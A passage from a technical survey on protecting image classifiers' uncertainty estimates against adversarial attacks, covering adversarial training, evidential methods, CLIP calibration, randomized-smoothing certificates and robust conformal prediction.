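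*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) used a more demanding test, in which the attacker optimised against the detector's own score. This meets the first requirement, but the attacker still aimed for a wrong label, so the natural next test would be an attack that leaves the label unchanged.

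## Training methods and guarantees that protect uncertainty estimates

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a network's answers robust. It exposes the network to attacks while the network is still learning. With parameters $\theta$ and loss $L$, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

For each batch of images, a few PGD steps approximate the inner maximum. An ordinary training step then adjusts the network's parameters to classify the perturbed images correctly. Each PGD step requires another gradient, so ten steps make training roughly ten times slower, and the network usually loses some accuracy on clean images.

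This objective protects the label and contains no uncertainty estimate. Ledda and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) argue that it also protects uncertainty, so users can rely on existing robust networks instead of designing a separate defence.

### Why a robust network is less confident

With two classes, entropy peaks on the class boundary, so training that stops under-confidence attacks from pushing images to the boundary also keeps the images' entropy below the maximum.

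Over-confidence attacks move away from the boundary, so they need a different argument. Suppose an input belongs to class A with probability $z$ and to class B otherwise. An ordinary network with unlimited training data learns to output exactly $z$ for class A. In adversarial training, the attacker lowers the probability of whichever label the input has. If the network outputs $\alpha$ for class A and the attacker can shift this by up to $\beta$, the average loss is

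$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives

$$\frac{z}{\alpha-\beta} = \frac{1-z}{1-\alpha-\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha = z - \beta(2z-1).$$

For $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the network learns to output 0.74 instead of 0.9, which raises its entropy from 0.47 to 0.83 bits. Training rules out an output of 0.9 because the attacker could then push the probability of class B from 0.1 to zero, making the loss on inputs labelled B infinite. Ledda and colleagues conclude that over-confidence attacks are harder on a robust network because its entropy is higher to begin with.

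In this example, the attacker can move the robust network's output between 0.54 and 0.94, which changes its entropy by up to 0.67 bits. The same shift applied to an output of 0.9 covers 0.7 to 1, where entropy varies by 0.88 bits. The robust network is therefore harder to manipulate, but an over-confidence attack can still lower its entropy to 0.33 bits, below the true value of 0.47.

The derivation treats $\beta$ as a fixed number, although it depends on the network's parameters. It therefore predicts how a network compensates for the weakness that remains after training, but not how far training reduces that weakness. It also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium where no further change to the parameters would help.

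With more than two classes, keeping the label fixed no longer limits the entropy much. If a network gives one of ten classes a probability of 0.2 and the others about 0.089 each, the predicted label is unambiguous, but the entropy is 3.26 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32. The assumption of unlimited data also removes all epistemic uncertainty, so the result applies only to aleatoric uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge these limits and offer the theory as a guide for experiments.

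### Twenty-three robust networks under attack

They then measured the uncertainty span of 23 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. Fifteen of the networks classify CIFAR-10 and eight classify ImageNet. For each of 8,000 test images per dataset, they used 150 PGD steps to search for the lowest and highest entropy, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table lists the top and bottom networks in each ranking and the network with the highest accuracy under ordinary attacks.

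| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under label attacks | Mean uncertainty span |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, C10 (unreliable result) | 93.7% | 64.2% | 0.149 |
| CIFAR-10, C2 (smallest reliable span) | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.335 |
| CIFAR-10, C11 (most robust labels) | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10, C14 (largest span) | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.920 |
| ImageNet, I8 (smallest span) | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.348 |
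| ImageNet, I6 (most robust labels) | 78.9% | 59.6% | 1.797 |
| ImageNet, I1 (largest span) | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.272 |

The spans are probably in nats, the usual unit in machine-learning software. If so, the maximum entropy is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for 1,000, and the reliable spans cover 15% to 40% of the possible range on CIFAR-10 and 20% to 33% on ImageNet. Ledda and colleagues flag C10 as unreliable because its architecture is prone to gradient masking. All the spans are lower bounds, because a better attack could only widen them.

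Networks with more robust labels tended to have smaller spans, but the link was weak. For example, C14 had the largest span on CIFAR-10 despite keeping 63.9% accuracy under attack. More importantly, the experiment included no ordinary network for comparison, so it ranks the 23 robust networks but does not measure how much adversarial training reduced their spans.

A second test mixed the 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 images from ten CIFAR-100 classes that were absent from the networks' training data. An over-confidence attack perturbed only the CIFAR-100 images. The table shows how well entropy separated the two groups.

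| Network | Mean span on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| C13 | 0.347 | 0.816 | 0.651 |
| C6 | 0.374 | 0.836 | 0.674 |
| C5 | 0.380 | 0.823 | 0.655 |
| C4 | 0.555 | 0.830 | 0.676 |
| C9 | 0.560 | 0.818 | 0.642 |
| C14 | 0.920 | 0.840 | 0.348 |

Five networks lost about half of their advantage over chance. C14, the best detector before the attack, became much worse than chance. When the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training photographs, C14's AUROC fell only from 0.943 to 0.914. Ledda and colleagues consider these results robust because attacks on undefended networks can make every unfamiliar image look more certain than any familiar one. That seems fair for five of the six networks, although a detector with an AUROC of 0.65 has little practical use.

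### Small spans and constant doubt

A network that is always equally unsure has an uncertainty span of zero, and its uncertainty estimate is useless. C2's results on clean images suggest that this is a practical concern: it is right 86% of the time, but its average confidence is only about 0.47, a gap of 0.39.

Dividing a network's logits by a constant can shrink the span of entropies an attacker can reach without making the network any more robust. Suppose an attacker can move the margin between two classes from 3 to anywhere between 1 and 5. The entropy then ranges from 0.84 to 0.06 bits, a span of 0.78 bits. Dividing the logits by 10 reduces the span to 0.04 bits. But with two classes this division preserves the order of the inputs by entropy, as compression scaling does, so the ranking is as easy to attack as before.

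The results on unfamiliar images are similar. The spans of C13 and C9 differ by a factor of 1.6, but the attack lowered their AUROC by almost the same amount (0.165 and 0.176). The span did single out C14, so it has some value as a warning. A fairer measure would compare the span with the difference in entropy between the network's right and wrong answers on clean data.

In a direct comparison with ordinary training, Emde and colleagues ran four attacks that raise or lower confidence without changing the label, and measured ECE with equal numbers of predictions in each bin.

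| Dataset and training | ECE, no attack | Highest ECE under the four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 3.1% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 20.7% | 25.6% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 3.7% | 47.2% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 9.0% | 13.5% |

The attack budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. Adversarial training clearly helped on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it made the confidence scores more stable, but the adversarially trained network was worse calibrated without an attack than the ordinary network was under attack. One over-confidence attack improved the adversarially trained ImageNet network's ECE to 0.9%, probably by offsetting the network's under-confidence.

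Under-confidence alone need not harm selective prediction. If wrong answers still have lower confidence scores than right ones, the user can set a lower threshold. The question is then whether adversarial training preserves that ranking.

### Evidential adversarial training

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* tested the ranking for six existing forms of adversarial training, using the same networks, training budget and image augmentations for each. Its main measure, AUGRC, is the share of all inputs that a system both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every possible acceptance rate. Lower values are better. For accuracy $a$ and the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones, the definition implies

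$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{(1-a)^2}{2} + a(1-a)(1-\text{AUROC}).$$

A method can therefore lower its AUGRC either by making fewer errors or by ranking them better. One of the six, IKL-AT, had a higher accuracy than basic adversarial training, averaged over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images (69.9% against 68.1%), but a slightly worse AUGRC (8.00% against 7.85%). IKL-AT must have ranked its errors less well, because its higher accuracy would otherwise have lowered its AUGRC. This is evidence against the idea that more robust labels bring better uncertainty estimates.

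The paper's own method, evidential adversarial training, uses a network that outputs Dirichlet concentration parameters $\alpha_k$, which encode the evidence for each class. During training, the attacker looks for the perturbation that changes $\log \alpha$ the most. The network then minimises

$$L_{\text{evidence}}(\alpha, y) + \lambda\, D\big(\log\alpha,\ \log\alpha^{\text{adv}}\big),$$

where $L_{\text{evidence}}$ rewards evidence for the true label of the clean image, $D$ measures the difference between the clean and attacked outputs, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Working with logarithms matters a great deal. In one test, penalising differences in $\alpha$ itself gave an AUGRC of 10.26%, compared with 6.67% for $\log\alpha$.

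Averaged over four kinds of augmentation, the method reached an accuracy of 71.8% and an AUGRC of 6.52%, compared with 70.3% and 7.68% for TRADES-AWP, the best existing method. The evaluation used PGD and AutoAttack (a standard combination of several attacks), both used only to change the label. Although the training attack targets the evidence, the main results do not include an attack that lowers or raises the network's uncertainty.

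With basic augmentation, the formula and the reported numbers imply an AUROC under AutoAttack of about 0.97 for the evidential method and 0.94 for TRADES-AWP, so the evidential method ranked its errors better. Basic adversarial training also reached about 0.97, and the evidential method's advantage over it came from higher accuracy.

These AUROC values are surprisingly high for networks under attack, probably because standard AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to change the predicted label. Every correct prediction in the test is therefore made on an unperturbed image. An attacker who wanted to spoil the ranking would also perturb the images that the network classifies correctly.

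Training with a label attack instead of an evidence attack made little difference. AUGRC was 6.38% and accuracy 71.3% with the label attack, compared with 6.67% and 71.5% with the evidence attack. Training with the evidence attack might still help against attacks on uncertainty, but a test that attacks only labels can't show this.

### Calibrating CLIP under attack

*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* applies a similar idea to CLIP. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog". The comparison gives a similarity $s_k$ between −1 and 1, which the method converts into evidence:

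$$\alpha_k = \exp\left(\frac{s_k+1}{0.07}\right).$$

The aleatoric estimate is the average entropy under the Dirichlet distribution, and the epistemic estimate is $K/(\alpha_0+K)$, which falls as the total evidence $\alpha_0$ grows. Fine-tuning updates only CLIP's image encoder. It combines the usual loss on attacked images with a penalty on the KL divergence between the Dirichlet distributions for attacked and clean images, which keeps the balance between classes and the total evidence close to their clean values.

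The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on a reduced version of ImageNet with a budget of 1/255 and tested it on 16 datasets. Average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from below 6% to 30.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 64.5% to 54.2%. The closest competitor was about as robust, at 30.5%, but its clean accuracy was only 49.9%. The Dirichlet penalty accounts for much of this difference. Aligning only the softmax outputs, which contain no information about total evidence, gave a clean accuracy of 45%.

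The method did badly on images unlike CLIP's training data. On microscope images of tissue, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 29.5%, compared with 46.8% for an older fine-tuning method. On satellite images it was 2.3%, compared with 11.4%.

Under AutoAttack with a budget of 2/255, the fine-tuned model had lower calibration error than the other fine-tuned models, and its aleatoric and epistemic estimates were better at identifying wrong answers. The epistemic results need some caution because the researchers computed them with a different temperature setting from the aleatoric ones, as the epistemic estimate was almost zero everywhere at CLIP's own setting. They argue that this changes the size of the values but not their order. However, total evidence is a sum over classes, and rescaling the similarities before summing can change which of two images has more evidence.

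All five attacks in the evaluation targeted CLIP's answers, so the results show only that the model's uncertainty is more informative under that kind of attack. An attacker could still make a wrong answer look reliable by raising the total evidence without changing the answer.

### Certified bounds on confidence

Testing against particular attacks can't rule out a better one. Certification proves a limit that holds for every perturbation within a budget. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves such limits for the confidence score.

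Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an input, adds different Gaussian noise to each and averages the network's outputs. After a small perturbation, the noisy copies still look much like noisy copies of the original, so the average can't change much. If the average probability of a class is $p$, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most $R$, the new average must lie between

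$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - R/\sigma\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + R/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $p = 0.9$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $R = 0.25$, the limits are 0.78 and 0.96. With two classes, the entropy must then stay between 0.23 and 0.75 bits, so no attack can produce a span above 0.53 bits. The spans measured on RobustBench networks come with no such upper limit.

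Kumar and colleagues also derive tighter limits from the whole distribution of scores among the noisy copies. Suppose every copy gives the class a probability of 0.55. The simple formula is based on the worst case, in which 55% of the copies give a probability of 1 and the rest give 0, so it allows the average to fall to 0.35. If all the scores are known to be 0.55, the average can't fall at all.

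The guarantee requires a lot of computation. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image in their experiments with smoothed networks. It also covers only small perturbations. On a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of length 0.25 spread evenly over all pixel values changes each by about one intensity level. Finally, the guarantee applies only to the smoothed average, so it does not limit how much the original network's confidence score can change.

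### Certified calibration

Bounds on individual confidence scores don't directly limit the calibration error of a whole set of predictions. Emde and colleagues derive limits on this set-level error for smoothed networks whose labels are certified not to change. Their simpler result bounds the Brier score, which here is the average squared difference between the confidence score and 1 for right answers or 0 for wrong ones. In the worst case, every right answer has its lowest possible confidence and every wrong answer its highest. If confidence must lie between 0.78 and 0.96, a right answer contributes at most $0.22^2 \approx 0.05$ and a wrong one at most $0.96^2 \approx 0.92$.

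ECE is harder to bound because a small change in confidence can move a prediction into another bin, and the attacker's best choice for one prediction depends on which others share its bin. Emde and colleagues search numerically for the worst combination of confidences. Their search found calibration errors up to 0.2 higher than gradient ascent did, but it may still miss the true maximum, so they call the result an approximate certificate.

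They also used attacks on calibration during training. They took smoothed networks that had already undergone adversarial training and trained them further on images perturbed to worsen either the Brier score or the ECE. The table gives the approximate worst-case ECE on CIFAR-10, in percent, for networks of similar certified accuracy.

| Perturbation length | Certified accuracy | Adversarial training only | With Brier attacks | With ECE attacks |
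|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8 | 27.1 | 27.2 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3 | 41.3 | 42.2 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4 | 52.1 | 47.1 |

This test covers attacks on uncertainty itself, since the worst case includes any manipulation of the confidence scores within the budget. The training helps noticeably at larger budgets, but the ECE can still reach 47%, so it offers little protection. On ImageNet the improvement was only 1% to 2%.

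*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) bounds the calibration error under attack in each confidence bin, without smoothing or retraining. The bound is the sum of the calibration error on clean data, a margin for sampling error, and the largest change in confidence that a perturbation of length $R$ could cause. The paper estimates this change as $R$ times the largest gradient of the confidence score in the bin. On eight medical image datasets, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins under several attacks with $R = 0.1$. It often failed on three datasets whose test images differed from the calibration images.

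This guarantee is not strict. It can fail in some bins because a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of an input, and the confidence score may change faster further away. The margin for sampling error also covers only chance differences in accuracy, not those an attacker causes by deliberately changing labels. The bounds are loose, typically differing from the measured error by 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tested attacks targeted labels or added random noise, so an attack on the confidence score might break more of the bounds.

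### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of possible answers, so a doctor might receive {pneumonia, bronchitis} instead of one diagnosis with a score. The method computes a score for each label, such as its softmax probability, and keeps every label whose score is above a threshold. To guarantee that at least 90% of the sets contain the true label, it sets the threshold so that about 90% of the true labels in a separate calibration set pass. The guarantee holds for any model as long as the new inputs come from the same source as the calibration data.

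An attacker breaks that condition. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) reports that even an imperceptible perturbation drastically reduces the share of sets that contain the true label. Robust versions of conformal prediction restore the guarantee by adding labels to the sets. Many compute the lowest score that an attacker could give the true label and adjust the threshold to match. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) obtains these lower limits from networks whose outputs can change only slowly with the input. Smoothing also provides these limits, but usually requires many noisy copies of each input.

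The method of Zargarbashi and colleagues needs only one noisy copy of each input. It applies the smoothing bound to the probability that the set contains the true label. If $R$ is half of $\sigma$, a perturbation can lower a probability of 0.963 to no less than 0.9. To guarantee 90% under attack, a system can therefore calibrate for 96.3% on noisy but unattacked inputs. Its sets were about as small as those of a method that needs 70 to 110 copies per input. The guarantee holds on average over the random noise, so the system has to draw new noise for every input. If the noise is fixed, an attacker can break the guarantee.

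*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) instead perturbs the calibration data. Stronger attacks during calibration make the prediction sets contain the true label more often during a later attack, so the user can choose the level of protection. Adversarial training made the sets smaller and therefore more informative.

Robust conformal prediction protects against one form of over-confidence, in which the system excludes the right answer from its prediction set, but it doesn't limit how large the sets can become. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that makes them as large as possible without knowing the system's threshold. A set that contains every diagnosis satisfies the guarantee but is useless to a doctor, so the attack does the same harm as an under-confidence attack.

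### Guarantees for epistemic uncertainty

None of these guarantees bounds epistemic uncertainty separately. Certified confidence and calibration apply to an averaged prediction, and a conformal set may contain both "cat" and "dog" either because the photograph is ambiguous or because the model has not learned to tell cats from dogs. Of the methods discussed so far, only the bounds for Gaussian processes cover an epistemic quantity, the posterior variance.

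For evidential networks, *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* proves that if an attack changes every $\log\alpha_k$ by at most $\rho$, the total evidence changes by a factor of at most $e^{\rho}$. For $\rho = 0.5$, the vacuity therefore stays between 61% and 165% of its original value. But the training method only penalises changes in $\log\alpha$ on the attacked images it generates, which doesn't guarantee a limit on $\rho$ for new images.

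The smoothing theorem of Kumar and colleagues could fill part of this gap, because it applies to any number with a known minimum and maximum. The mutual information of a five-network ensemble lies between 0 and 2.32 bits. If its average over the noisy copies is 0.8 bits and $R$ is half of $\sigma$, the theorem guarantees that no attack can move this average below 0.43 or above 1.25 bits. No published work appears to have tested this. The noise may make the networks disagree about familiar images, which would leave the certified number stable but much less useful for detecting unfamiliar images.
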